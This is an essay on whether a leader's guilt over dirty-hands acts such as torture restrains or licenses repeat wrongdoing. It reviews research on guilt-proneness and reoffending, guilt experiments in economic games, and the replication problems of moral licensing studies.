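A leader may treat his suffering as atonement. He feels he must make up for what he did, suffers until he thinks he has, and faces the next case with a clear conscience. If so, he should be readier to break the rule again after his suffering ends than during it. Experimenters could test this by giving some wrongdoers a way to atone, withholding it from others, and then offering all of them the same temptation. Those who had atoned should give in more often.

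Suffering may instead convince the leader that he is a good man. If his guilt is evidence of good character to the public, as Walzer holds, he can treat it as evidence too. That belief could excuse unrelated wrongs, whereas atonement would excuse only the wrong he atoned for. A leader who felt guilty about torture might therefore also become readier to lie to parliament. Researchers would need to show that guilt raised his opinion of himself and that this made him readier to do wrong. The effect should shrink if he learned that many cruel men feel guilty too.

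Some people make guilt part of a heroic identity, seeing themselves as strong enough to bear what others can't. Lengyel's communists did this, and Heinrich Himmler encouraged SS officers to do it. Such a person has a reason to seek burdens. The strongest evidence that he did so would be a case in which he knew of a harmless way to prevent a disaster but chose a terrible one. Volunteering for dirty work is weaker evidence, because a conscientious person may take on a dreadful job to spare someone else.

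A leader may also think that he has already lost his innocence, and how much this changes his later decisions depends on whether he was protecting his innocence or the prisoner. Suppose he would not order torture for the first time unless he expected it to save at least 100 lives. He requires 80 of those because he wants never to have ordered torture, and 20 because torture wrongs the prisoner. Once he has given the order, only the second reason remains, so his threshold drops to 20 lives. If he had set the threshold at 100 only out of concern for the prisoner, it would stay there, because the next prisoner matters as much as the last.

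If lost innocence is the cause, a leader's threshold for breaking a rule should fall sharply after the first violation and change little after later ones. But a leader who felt no guilt might show the same drop because he had learned how to break the rule. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare people who felt guilty after a first violation with otherwise similar people who did not.

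Penance could help show whether a guilty leader keeps breaking rules because he thinks his suffering atones for it or because he thinks he has no innocence left to lose. Walzer liked the Catholic idea that a guilty politician should undergo a definite penalty, after which his hands would be clean again. If the leader thinks he has lost his innocence for good, such a penalty should make him more cautious, because it gives him innocence to protect again. But if he thinks suffering atones for wrongdoing, the penalty should make him readier to break the rules, because he will know when he has suffered enough.

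### Whether a licence shows that the guilt was never serious

Walzer's defenders can reply that a man who treats his guilt as permission never seriously believed he was guilty. They can appeal to Walzer's example of the firing squad, in which a man comforted by the chance that he fired a blank never seriously believed the prisoner was innocent. By the same reasoning, a leader who feels better about torturing the next prisoner because he wept over the last one cannot have minded the torture very much.

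This reply can make the restraint claim true by definition. Suppose ten leaders say they feel guilty about ordering torture, and four of them later order it again on weaker evidence. If defenders dismiss those four as insincere, the six still counted as guilty all held back. But no result could have counted against the claim, since defenders would have dismissed any leader who became more willing to order torture. Voters couldn't use the claim either, because they would learn whether a leader's guilt was serious only after seeing what the leader did next. Critics can make their own claim impossible to disprove in the same way, by treating every repeated violation as proof that guilt licensed it and attributing every refusal to some other motive.

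The firing squad also suggests a way to test how serious a man's guilt is without waiting to see whether he kills again. Researchers could offer guilty people a comforting excuse, such as a lawyer's approval or colleagues to share the blame, and see who still felt guilty. They could then check separately whether that guilt made those people slower to break the rule again than they would otherwise have been. The test could fail to show this, so a positive result would support the claim that guilt restrains.

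Measuring seriousness this way gives the defenders a good reply to the leader who uses suffering to make up for his wrongs or to prove his goodness, because his guilt ends up comforting him. They have a much weaker reply to Savinkov's terrorist, who would refuse the blank cartridge. He insists that he is a murderer, and his sacrifice is worthless to him unless his guilt is real. A leader who thinks he has lost his innocence for good takes no comfort from his guilt either, and he may order the next interrogation because he is sure he is guilty.

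## Do people who feel guilt break the rule less often afterwards?

Released prisoners are one of the better groups for testing whether guilt restrains people. They have already broken a serious rule, most will have chances to break it again, and arrest records give at least a rough count of those who do. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *After Committing a Crime, Guilt and Shame Predict Re-Offense*, two out of three inmates in the United States are behind bars again within three years of release.

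### Offenders who are prone to guilt

Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez (2014), in *Two Faces of Shame*, assessed 476 jail inmates soon after they arrived. They measured how prone each inmate was to guilt, to shame, and to blaming other people or circumstances (externalization of blame). They interviewed 332 of the inmates a year after release and obtained arrest records for 446. Inmates who were more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend during that year.

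Shame-proneness did not predict reoffending overall, apparently because it had two opposite effects. Inmates prone to shame tended to blame others, and those who blamed others reoffended more. But among inmates who blamed others to the same degree, those more prone to shame reoffended less.

The result about blame matters for Walzer's politician because he could easily come to blame the bombers for the torture. He admits that he did wrong, but he also thinks they left him no acceptable choice. If blaming others makes people more willing to offend again, his own explanation for giving the order may counteract his guilt.

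In *Remorse, Psychopathology, Psychopathic Characteristics, and Recidivism among Adolescent Offenders*, Spice (2013) followed 97 young people aged 12 to 17 on probation in British Columbia. He measured their guilt-proneness by describing fifteen everyday mishaps, such as throwing a ball that hits a friend in the face, and asking how likely they were to react in various ways. Apologizing and making sure the friend feels better counts towards guilt, feeling stupid for throwing badly counts towards shame, and thinking the friend needs more practice at catching counts as blaming others.

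Over the next six months, the young people with higher guilt scores offended less and those with higher shame scores offended more. Guilt still helped predict reoffending after Spice allowed for their age at first arrest, their drug and alcohol problems and how many of their friends were delinquent. An earlier study of prisoners by Hosser and colleagues also linked guilt to less reoffending but, as Spice points out, it had not allowed for these risks.

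The answer scored as guilt in the ball story is an apology, so Miceli and Castelfranchi's objection to measuring guilt by amends applies here too. Spice used a second questionnaire about the offences his participants had actually committed, with statements such as "I will never forgive myself for what I have done". These statements describe something much closer to the guilt of someone who has ordered torture. But only 58 of the young people completed the questionnaire, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

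Counting offences is difficult too. At the three-month interview, 36% of the young people admitted to more offences than their probation files showed. Guilt-prone teenagers may be more willing to confess to an interviewer, which would make guilt look less restraining than it is. It would look more restraining if teenagers who want to make a good impression exaggerate their guilt and hide their offences. In *Assessing Jail Inmates' Proneness to Shame and Guilt*, Tangney, Stuewig and colleagues (2011) tested an offenders' version of the questionnaire on 550 inmates and examined whether it measured something other than the wish to look good.

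The link between guilt and good behaviour appears well beyond these two groups. *The relation between self-conscious emotions and delinquency* (Spruit et al., 2016) combined 25 studies and found a correlation of −0.278 between guilt and delinquency, and a weaker one of −0.130 for shame. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. If half the people in a group were guilt-prone and half were delinquent, a correlation of −0.278 would mean that about 36% of the guilt-prone people were delinquent, compared with 64% of the others. That difference would be useful to a parole board, but a board that relied on it would still misjudge many people.

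### What guilt-prone people have in common

None of these researchers randomly assigned people to feel guilt. Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez measured guilt-proneness before the inmates reoffended, so the new offences cannot have affected the scores. But guilt-prone inmates may also be less impulsive, or have families who keep them out of trouble. Either difference could produce the same pattern even if guilt had no effect, which is the selection effect from the example of the hundred leaders.

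One way to reduce the problem is to compare people with similar records. Walters (2022), in *Conscience and delinquency*, combined studies that assessed young people's consciences and then checked for delinquency months or years later. He treated empathy, guilt and moral reasoning as the parts of conscience. Young people with stronger consciences were later less delinquent. The correlations were modest to moderate, and fell to weak to modest but remained statistically significant after Walters controlled for earlier delinquency.

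So a good part of the original link probably reflects differences that were already there. Walters's method may also underestimate the effect of guilt. If guilt had already kept some of these children out of trouble before the first assessment, adjusting for their clean records would hide part of its effect. His results are also for conscience as a whole, and guilt may not be the part that matters most. *Effectiveness of moral developmental interventions for youth engaged in delinquent behavior* (Heynen, 2023) cites earlier meta-analyses in which reoffending was more closely tied to moral judgement, and to understanding what other people feel, than to guilt or shame. This is some reason to doubt that a leader's guilt will make up for his bad judgement.

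The organisational psychologist Taya Cohen and her colleagues study people who mostly have no criminal convictions. In a 2012 paper, Cohen, Panter and Turan define guilt-proneness as a tendency to feel bad about personal wrongdoing even when nobody else knows about it. They report that guilt-prone American adults make fewer unethical business decisions and are more honest when money is at stake. For one item on the group's questionnaire, people say how likely they would be to feel uncomfortable about keeping extra change that a shop assistant gave them by mistake.

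This questionnaire partly addresses Miceli and Castelfranchi's point because it scores feeling bad about an act separately from wanting to repair it. *Empathy, Guilt Proneness, and Gender*, a study of 568 people in several countries, used only the part about feeling bad, and guilt-prone people still reported more helpful behaviour. Making amends therefore can't fully explain why guilt-prone people score well, at least on helping.

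Cohen's findings bear mostly on the reluctance before an act that Williams valued, because she treats guilt-proneness largely as expecting to feel bad. Expected guilt does seem to matter. *Guilt, Shame and Academic Misconduct* describes research by Curtis and colleagues in which students who expected to feel guilt and shame were less inclined to try contract cheating (getting somebody else to do their assignments). But students who intend not to cheat may still do it, and these students had no disaster to prevent by cheating.

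There is similar evidence from children. *The Relation of Moral Emotion Attributions to Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior* combines 42 studies of 8,009 people aged 4 to 20, in which researchers typically asked how someone would feel after doing something wrong. Young people who expected moral emotions such as guilt behaved less antisocially (d = 0.39). The link was stronger when they predicted their own feelings than when they predicted a story character's.

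### Making people feel guilty

Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au tested the effect of guilt in a 2003 paper using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. Partway through a series of rounds, they had some participants write about an experience that had made them feel guilty. Among players who had been uncooperative, those who wrote about guilt then cooperated more than those who did not. Because the experimenters decided who would feel guilty, this is evidence that guilt caused the difference.

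In one experiment, participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. Among proposers who made selfish offers, most of those who felt guilty about it made a generous offer when they played again a week later. Far fewer of those who felt no guilt did so.

This experiment resembles the leader's situation more closely than almost any other research, because someone does wrong, feels guilty about it and meets the same temptation again. But Ketelaar and Au did not choose who felt guilty this time, and those who felt bad after a selfish offer might have been more generous the next week anyway. The first experiment is therefore better evidence that guilt can change behaviour, although the second is better evidence of what guilt over an actual wrong might do.

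De Hooge, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans followed up this work in 2007 and again found that guilt made selfish participants more cooperative, whereas shame did not. This is encouraging for the claim that guilt restrains people, since selfish players are the ones who need restraining. It is less encouraging for cases such as torture, because the players gained only a few coins by being selfish and could stop without putting anyone in danger, while a leader who refuses to order torture may believe that he is letting people die.

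Guilt may also benefit strangers less than these games suggest. Cryder, Springer and Morewedge (2012), in *Guilty Feelings, Targeted Actions*, ran five experiments to test whether guilt makes people more generous in general or leads them to correct the particular wrong they did. Guilty participants shared more only with the person they had wronged, and only when that person could notice the gesture. This fits Ketelaar and Au's first experiment if the uncooperative players attributed their guilt to exploiting their partner, who was still there and could see them change.

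The leader's second victim is usually someone new. He may feel terrible about the rebel leader he had tortured, visit him in hospital and get him good doctors, but he hasn't yet wronged the next man the police bring in. If guilt works as Cryder and colleagues found, it could make him kinder to the first prisoner without protecting the second. For guilt to restrain him, he would have to believe he had wronged prisoners in general, or broken a rule that matters, and not just wronged the man he hurt.

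*Guilt makes us more prosocial*, a press release on AlphaGalileo, describes a study of nearly 8,000 people in 20 countries that compared the effects of guilt and of shame over what others might think. People behaved better when they understood how their decisions affected others, which the researchers attribute to guilt. Shame had little effect. Many participants avoided guilt by choosing not to learn how their decisions would affect other people.

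A head of government can avoid feeling guilty far more easily than someone in an experiment can. After losing a night's sleep over an interrogator's report, he may ask officials to leave out the details and tell him only whether the information was useful. He would then be readier to approve the next interrogation because he had learned how to avoid the guilt. Someone who feels no guilt has no reason to avoid the details. A rule requiring leaders to read every report in full, or to meet the prisoner, would make guilt harder to avoid.

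### When someone else pays

Guilt can also harm others by making people too attentive to the person they wronged. De Hooge and colleagues tested this in a series of experiments published in 2011. In a typical version, participants divided money among themselves, someone they had wronged and an uninvolved third person. Guilty participants gave more to the person they had wronged than other participants did, but they took the extra money from the third person's share and kept about as much for themselves as they would have without the guilt.

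An experiment with only two people would not have shown this, because the guilty participant would have looked generous with nobody else there to lose out. Many guilt experiments have involved only two people, so their results may make guilt seem more beneficial overall than it is.

The first difficulty in applying the experiment to a leader who had a prisoner tortured is working out which person in it he resembles. He feels he owes something to both the prisoner and the citizens he is supposed to protect. If he thinks mostly about the prisoner, he might compensate him with money meant for the families of people killed in the bombings. That would be unfair to the families but would not make the leader more willing to order torture.

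Things could go much worse if he feels guilty towards the citizens. Suppose the first interrogation shakes him so much that he refuses to approve the second, and a bomb then kills thirty people in an apartment building. He now believes he has wronged the citizens, and the next prisoner is the bystander. Guilt would give him a reason to make it up to the citizens at that prisoner's expense, by approving the interrogation, perhaps on weaker evidence than he demanded the first time. The claim that guilt restrains him depends on his feeling guilty towards the prisoner, and nothing in these experiments ensures that he will.

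A leader who keeps in mind his debts to both the prisoner and the bereaved families could also be slower to act in either direction, and might look harder for a way to find the bombs without torture. But the families are more visible to him. They can ask to see him and appear on the evening news, whereas the prisoner is in a cell and may have no one to speak for him. If the leader feels guiltiest toward the people he sees, he will usually decide against the prisoner. This prediction goes some way beyond the experiments, in which the third party lost a little money.

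### Acts that people think were necessary

Most of the people in these studies had no good reason for what they did. A teenager who steals from a shop may have excuses, but he rarely believes the theft was for the best. Someone who makes a stingy offer in a game knows he could have offered more. The leader, by contrast, believes he was right to order torture, all things considered.

*Feeling One Thing and Doing Another* summarizes the usual explanation for why guilt improves behaviour. People tend to feel guilt about things they could have controlled, such as not trying hard enough, and it is easier to change one thing you do than to change who you are. A guilty student can resolve to work harder before the next exam. Walzer's politician thinks he did a specific wrong but doesn't think he should have acted differently, so he has nothing obvious to change.

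He could still change how he decides. He might require a second source before he believes that a prisoner knows where a bomb is, or insist that the police first try every other way of finding it. Guilt would then work as Hare and Williams hoped. But he would have to suspect that he made the first decision badly, and a leader who is certain that he had to act as he did may see no reason to review how he decided.

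Research on office workers gets a little closer to his position. Management researchers call wrongs that employees commit to help their employer "unethical pro-organizational behaviour". *Research on the consequences of employees' unethical pro-organizational behavior* measured it with statements such as "If it would help my organization, I would exaggerate the truth" (to customers, about its products). The researchers also asked employees how they felt when they recalled unethical things they had done in recent weeks to protect the organization.

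These employees had a cause, helping the company to sell more, but that does not mean they thought lying was necessary. An employee may have exaggerated mainly to please his manager. The guilt scale also included "shame" and "dissatisfaction", so someone who was merely unhappy about what he did could score high. Researchers could adapt the method to test repetition by asking whether each act seemed necessary at the time, measuring guilt on its own and counting how often the same employees misled customers over the following months.

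Soldiers are a more serious comparison. Psychologists use the term "moral injury" for the lasting distress that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Brett Litz and colleagues published an influential account in 2009. The act need not be a crime. A soldier at a checkpoint may follow orders and fire on a car that does not stop, then find a family inside. He may believe for the rest of his life both that he had to shoot and that he did something unforgivable, which is nearly the state of mind Walzer describes.

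Litz and colleagues wanted to understand how such soldiers suffer and how therapists can help them. Shira Maguen and colleagues reported in 2010 that American soldiers who had killed in Iraq had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, more alcohol abuse and more anger than those who had not, after allowing for how much combat they had seen. Neither paper measures whether a guilty soldier is slower to fire the next time a car approaches. Guilt might make him wait another second, but anger or fear might make him shoot sooner, and a therapist who relieves his guilt could change his behaviour in either direction.

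It would be hard to answer this question by comparing soldiers' records, because how often a soldier fires depends on his orders, where his unit is and how many cars fail to stop. Those who suffer most may also leave the army or move to a desk job, so they would not fire again whatever their guilt had done to their judgement. A study of only the soldiers still on checkpoints would therefore be a study of those best able to live with what they had done.

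## Do good deeds license bad ones?

Critics of the dirty-hands theory worry that a leader will feel entitled to break a rule again because he meant well the first time, or because he suffered for it. Since 2001, psychologists have studied a much milder version of this, called moral licensing, in experiments where people do something good, or think about their own good qualities, and then get a chance to behave badly. The idea quickly became popular, but the effect usually shrank or disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments with more people.

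### Credits and credentials

Psychologists have two explanations for why a good deed might lead to a bad one. One is that good deeds earn moral credits, which people then use to excuse questionable acts. *Moral Licensing*, a set of slides by Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, compares this to a "moral balance sheet". A woman who gives blood in the morning and pads her expenses in the afternoon knows she is doing something slightly wrong, but she thinks giving blood makes up for it. *Moral licensing*, by Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017), describes a version of this proposed by Sonya Sachdeva and her colleagues. Each person has a usual sense of how moral he is, and a good deed lifts him above it. He can then do something a little bad without feeling worse about himself than usual.

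The other explanation is that good deeds provide moral credentials, a record that makes the next act look innocent. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, imagine a personnel manager who has just objected to some racist remarks and then prefers a white applicant to an equally qualified Black one. Because he objected to the remarks, he can still think of himself as free of racism. He doesn't feel that he has used up any moral credit, because he doesn't think he did anything wrong.

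A leader who relied on credits would know that the next interrogation was wrong but think he had earned some leeway. His credits would eventually run out, and he would have to do more good before he could excuse another interrogation. Credentials wouldn't run out in this way, so a leader who relied on them could go on ordering interrogations for years.

Moral credentials should help most when an act is open to more than one interpretation. Torture is plainly harmful, but a leader's reasons for ordering it may be unclear even to him. He may be acting on good intelligence or out of anger about the last bombing. If he is already sure that he is humane, he will probably assume he is acting on the intelligence and not examine his motives closely.

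### The early experiments

Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published the first experiments on licensing in 2001. In one, participants had a chance to disagree with obviously sexist statements. Those who did were later more likely to recommend a man for a traditionally male job.

In another experiment, participants made two hiring decisions. They first chose among several applicants based on their profiles. The experimenters made one applicant much stronger than the others, and varied whether this was a white man or someone from a disadvantaged group. Participants then considered a different job and said whether they would prefer to hire a man or a woman, or a white or a Black person. Those who'd had the chance to choose a strong applicant from a disadvantaged group for the first job were more willing to favour men or white people for the second.

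The experimenters decided who got this chance, which is an advantage over the research on guilt-prone prisoners. But choosing the best applicant requires no sacrifice and is a modest good deed. Ethan Meyers raised another problem in his review of a plan to repeat the experiment (collected in Chambers, 2023, *Revisiting moral licensing*). He argued that if credentials work by changing how people interpret the second act, an experiment should measure that interpretation, but Monin and Miller had measured only people's preferences.

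Sachdeva and her colleagues tried to make people feel more or less moral without having them do anything good. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014) obtained the original materials and describe the procedure in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*. The experimenters said they were studying handwriting and gave each participant nine words that were flattering (such as "caring" and "generous"), unflattering (such as "greedy" and "disloyal") or neutral (such as "book" and "keys"). Participants copied each word four times, thought about it for several seconds, and wrote a short story about themselves using the words. After answering some unrelated questions, they read an invitation from the laboratory to pledge a small donation to a good cause. Those who had written stories with the flattering words pledged less.

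In a later experiment, participants wrote the same kinds of stories and then imagined managing a factory. All the manufacturers had agreed to run filters 60% of the time to remove toxic gases, which was expensive for each factory but good for everyone else. When participants decided how often to run their own filters, those who had written flattering stories chose to run theirs less.

Both experiments were small, with 46 people each, split into groups of 14 to 17. Compared with neutral stories, flattering ones had medium-sized effects on donations (d = 0.62) and on the filters (d = 0.59). But the 95% confidence intervals ran from about −0.1 to 1.3 or more, so the true effects could have been anywhere from zero to very large.

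The differences among all three groups were statistically significant, but that is weaker support for licensing than it seems. People who write about being greedy may give more to make up for it, and this alone could explain why they give more than people who write about being generous. An experiment needs a neutral group to show that the flattering stories had an effect. In *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, Mullen and Monin (2016) found that many licensing studies had no such group. They call these "donut" designs because the middle is missing.

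### An average of about 0.3

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies of 7,397 people and found an average effect of d = 0.31, meaning that the average person who has just done a good deed behaves worse than about 62% of people who haven't. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017) combined 106 results, many of them from the same studies, and found an effect of 0.319.

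Two of those 106 results were wrong. They came from a 2010 experiment in which people who had chosen from a range of environmentally friendly products later cheated and stole more than people who had chosen from ordinary ones. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch recorded effects of 3.19 and 3.55, which are implausibly large for psychology. Kuper and Bott traced the mistake to the original article, which had reported standard errors as standard deviations, and put the correct figure at about 0.5. They also merged results from the same participants, which left 76 results with an average effect of 0.27.

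A more serious problem is that researchers and journals tend to publish experiments that find an effect. With two groups of 40 people each, a typical size in this literature, the difference between them has to reach about 0.45 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.1 and journals published only significant results in the expected direction, every published study would make the effect look at least four times as large as it was. Averaging the studies would not correct this. Blanken and colleagues had already found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

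Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch thought their result was safe from publication bias because they calculated that it would take 4,531 missing studies with no effect to make their average statistically insignificant. But Kuper and Bott point out that this calculation assumes the missing studies would average zero. If licensing did not exist, some experiments would still favour it by chance and others would go against it. Journals would publish the favourable ones, so the unpublished ones would average less than zero, and far fewer of them would be needed to make the published average insignificant.

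### Two corrections for missing studies

Kuper and Bott used two methods to estimate what the average effect would be if every study had been available. The first, PET-PEESE, relies on the sizes of the studies. Small studies give less precise results, so they need a larger effect to be significant. If researchers have left non-significant results unpublished, the small studies that remain will show larger effects than the big ones. Monin and Miller's results, as listed by Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch, fit this pattern, with effects of 0.26 for 140 people, 0.71 for 110 and 0.91 for 20.

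The method plots each study's effect against its standard error (a measure of imprecision), fits a line through all the points, and extends it to a standard error of zero, which an infinitely large study would have. Kuper and Bott's line starts at an effect of −0.05 and rises by 1.36 for each unit of standard error, so it predicts roughly these effects:

| People in the study | Standard error | Predicted effect (d) |
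|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 600 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| No limit | 0 | −0.05 |

The corrected estimate, in the last row, is −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.16. With this method, there is no sign of licensing, though a small effect is still possible.

The second method, a three-parameter selection model, uses whether each result was statistically significant. It estimates the average effect, how much the true effect varies between studies, and how likely an insignificant result is to be published compared with a significant one. If insignificant results are half as likely to be published, the model in effect counts each published one twice. The corrected estimate was 0.18, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.29, so a licensing effect remained at a little over half its original size.

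The methods can disagree because each may be wrong in a different way. PET-PEESE treats any link between small studies and large effects as a sign of unpublished studies that found no effect. But researchers might sensibly run small studies when they expect a large effect and bigger ones when they expect a small effect. The method would then correct for a bias that wasn't there. Kuper and Bott doubt that this happened, because researchers know little about when licensing is strong. Several of the biggest studies were also replications of small ones, and they found much smaller effects.

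The selection model's result depends on where researchers set the threshold for statistical significance. Kuper and Bott first used the usual 5% level. But some licensing researchers had described results that just missed this level as "marginally significant", or had used a more lenient test. When Kuper and Bott adjusted the threshold to allow for this, the estimated effect fell to about 0.05 or lower. They had not planned this analysis and warn readers to treat it cautiously.

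The two methods nearly agree for European studies, at 0.10 and 0.11, but for North American studies they give −0.13 and 0.31, a gap too large to be chance. Kuper and Bott conclude that the average effect is probably very small and that even 0.18 may be too high. An earlier case supports taking the lower estimate seriously. PET-PEESE reduced the estimated effect for ego depletion, the idea that people use up their willpower, from 0.62 to about zero, and large new experiments then failed to find the effect.

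### Repeating the experiments

Such corrections are always guesses about studies nobody has seen. Researchers can avoid the problem by repeating an experiment with many more people and publishing the result whatever it is.

Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues repeated Sachdeva's experiments with 105 and then 150 students in the Netherlands, and then with 940 Americans online. None of the three attempts found licensing. When they combined their results with the originals, the effect was 0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.35. However, between 44% and 56% of the participants in each attempt didn't follow the instructions, and instead wrote about someone else or used the words to deny having the quality. In the two Dutch experiments, participants who wrote about their own good qualities still behaved no differently from the neutral group. Blanken and colleagues concluded that this method probably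 doesn't produce licensing, and left open whether some other method does.

Monin and Miller's experiment with sexist statements held up better when it was repeated. Many Labs 3, a project in which many laboratories ran the same experiments, repeated it with 3,134 people and found an effect of 0.15. Kuper and Bott note that this is less than half the averages in the earlier meta-analyses. This result is still the best single piece of evidence that licensing exists, because so many people took part.

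The hiring experiment did not replicate. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated it with 932 Americans as a registered report, in which reviewers approve the plan before anyone collects data. In the choice between ethnic groups, the effect was between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on which participants were included. In the choice between men and women, it was between −0.50 and −0.38, so the chance to hire someone from a disadvantaged group made people less inclined to favour men for the next job.

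Attitudes may have changed since 2001. In *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect* (Chambers, 2024), Štěpán Bahník, who reviewed the finished study, suggested that participants used to feel they were choosing the star applicant despite her sex or race, and may now feel they are choosing her because of it. If he is right, the same choice could mean something different to people now, and the replication would be weak evidence about whether the original result was sound at the time. But this would be a poor defence of licensing as a general law, because nobody could predict when licensing would occur.

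Later studies have also failed to support other well-known results. Kuper and Bott cite three failed attempts, with 1,274 people in all, to repeat the finding that buying green products makes people cheat. A 2008 experiment found that endorsing Barack Obama made some Americans more willing to favour white people over Black people. Daniel Effron, who co-wrote that study, later worked with Giurge and Lin on *Moral credentials and the 2020 democratic presidential primary*, which tested whether endorsing a woman for president would similarly make Democrats more willing to favour men. Two large experiments, the first with 2,143 people, found no evidence that it did.

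Donnelly and colleagues randomly chose which licensing experiments to replicate, to avoid the criticism that they had picked the weakest ones. They narrowed 224 articles related to licensing to about 110 experiments that they could run online. PhD students in a course at Berkeley each repeated one, and at least one other student checked the work. The students registered their plans in advance and aimed for two and a half times as many participants as the original experiment had.

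The replications produced 25 findings. In the original studies, 73% of the findings had shown licensing. In the replications, only two (8%) did, and one of those was only marginally significant. Another five (20%) showed consistency, with good deeds leading to more good behaviour, and 72% showed neither. If good deeds had no effect, 25 tests would produce about one significant result by chance, so one clear case of licensing is very weak evidence. The five cases of consistency are harder to attribute to chance, though two came from the same paper.

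The original experiments were also too small. Half of them had less than a 59% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they reported, and half had about an 11% chance or less of detecting an effect as small as the one the students found. If the students' figures are close to the truth, most of these experiments should have failed to detect licensing. That 73% of them succeeded suggests that many failures went unpublished, or that researchers analysed their data in ways that favoured licensing.

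Donnelly and colleagues mention several limits. They could test only experiments that worked online, and statements about race from 2011 might strike people differently a decade later. The experiments also had little in common. In one, Christians prayed before deciding how much to give to charity, and in another, people learned whether lottery money had come from a state agency or a casino. Because the studies were chosen at random, such experiments counted as much as more careful ones. The results therefore give strong reason to distrust the literature as a whole, but they cannot rule out licensing in particular settings.

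### Whether anyone is watching

One such setting may be when other people can see what someone does. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. They had predicted in advance that licensing would be stronger when people were observed, because a good deed improves a person's reputation and makes others more forgiving. The average effect was g = 0.65 when participants were observed and 0.13 when they were not. (Hedges's g is nearly the same measure as d.)

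After a correction for publication bias, the figures were 0.51 when people were observed and −0.01 when they were not. Rotella and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data. These favored the existence of licensing by about nine to one when people were observed, and its absence by about the same ratio when they were not. This could explain why so many online replications failed, since people alone at a computer have nobody to impress.

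As is usual in a meta-analysis, this comparison is between separate experiments, and those that observed participants may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as using a more striking good deed. A better test would randomly assign people to be watched or left alone in the same experiment. Rotella and colleagues also found that licensing was no stronger when the outcome was ambiguous. That counts somewhat against the credentials explanation, which predicts that people most easily excuse an act they can interpret in more than one way.

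If the findings about observation are right, it matters a good deal whether a leader admits his guilt to other people or only to himself. Weber's suffering servant keeps his guilt private, and these results give no reason to expect it to license anything. But if a president confesses on television that he ordered torture, looks stricken as he says it, and is admired for it, he may expect the public to forgive him next time too. That could lower his threshold for breaking the rules again. He could calculate this coldly, without feeling any better about himself. Hall's worry that citizens will watch a guilty leader less closely would then be more pressing than the worry about his conscience.

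### A leader who begins with a wrong

Licensing experiments begin with a good deed, but a leader deciding whether to order torture a second time has already done something terrible. The experiments fit his situation better before he first orders it. Walzer's politician had condemned torture often and angrily during his campaign, much as Monin and Miller's participants rejected sexist statements. When officials first ask him to authorize torture, his good record may make it easier to break the rule, because he can tell himself that a man with that record would never agree unless he had to.

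A leader's refusals might also license later wrongdoing. Effron, Monin and Miller reported in 2012 that people can feel licensed by bad things they could have done but didn't. A leader who has turned down nine requests to torture prisoners could then find it easier to approve the tenth, even if the evidence is no better. That would be a problem for Walzer's picture of the morally strong leader who refuses repeatedly, since each refusal would make the next one harder. But the effects were small, at 0.20 and 0.28 in a study of 157 people, and Kuper and Bott cite the paper as an example of counting marginal results in favour of licensing.

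After a leader first breaks the rule against torture, licensing applies only if he sees something good in what he did, such as his purpose of saving the people in the apartment buildings. Licensing could then make him readier to order torture again, because he would feel he had earned some leeway. But a desire to be consistent could have the same effect. If he thinks of the first order as an act of protection, consistency would call for protecting the city again by the same means. The failure of so many licensing experiments is therefore limited reassurance, because a leader who is proud of what he did can do it again without feeling he has earned any leeway. His response to an unrelated temptation, such as a bribe, would help to distinguish the two explanations. He might be readier to take the bribe if he felt he had earned some leeway, but should be readier to refuse it if he saw himself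 as the city's protector.

He might instead count his suffering as a good deed. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Gneezy and colleagues in which good deeds that cost people nothing led to licensing, while costly ones led to consistency. Guilt is painful, so if it works like a costly good deed, it should make the leader more scrupulous. But lying awake over a prisoner is very different from giving up some money, and Donnelly and colleagues say that researchers do not understand well when each effect occurs.

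Mullen and Monin's review gives another reason to doubt that licensing would extend to torture. They found that people are more likely to show licensing when they think concretely about what they have accomplished, provided the second act does not blatantly threaten an identity they cherish. Running a factory's filters a little less often threatens hardly anyone's self-image. Ordering torture would threaten the identity of a man who had built his career on opposing it, but it would be less of a threat to someone who had come to see himself as the person strong enough to give such orders.

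A few experiments come closer to the leader's situation. They study prospective licensing, in which people excuse a present wrong by a good deed they expect to do later. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch describe a 2015 study by Cascio and Plant, in which people who said they planned to give blood became more likely to express racist attitudes. The leader also excuses a present wrong by a future good, but he expects the torture itself to save lives, whereas giving blood has nothing to do with racism. He cannot save the lives without the torture, so his excuse is much stronger than the blood donor's.

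In 2016, Prinsen and colleagues came closer to testing whether people who break a rule for what they think is a good reason become readier to break it again. Donnelly and colleagues report their finding that people who imagined breaking a diet for a good reason were more willing to imagine eating chocolate pie. But a diet is not a moral rule, nobody suffers when someone breaks it, and the participants only imagined both the lapse and the pie.

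Nobody appears to have tested directly whether people who break a moral rule for a good purpose treat that purpose, or their suffering over breaking the rule, as a good deed that licenses them to break it again. The main reviews could hardly have answered this question, because Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch excluded prospective licensing and studies that begin with a bad deed, and Donnelly and colleagues included only experiments meant to produce licensing by a good deed.

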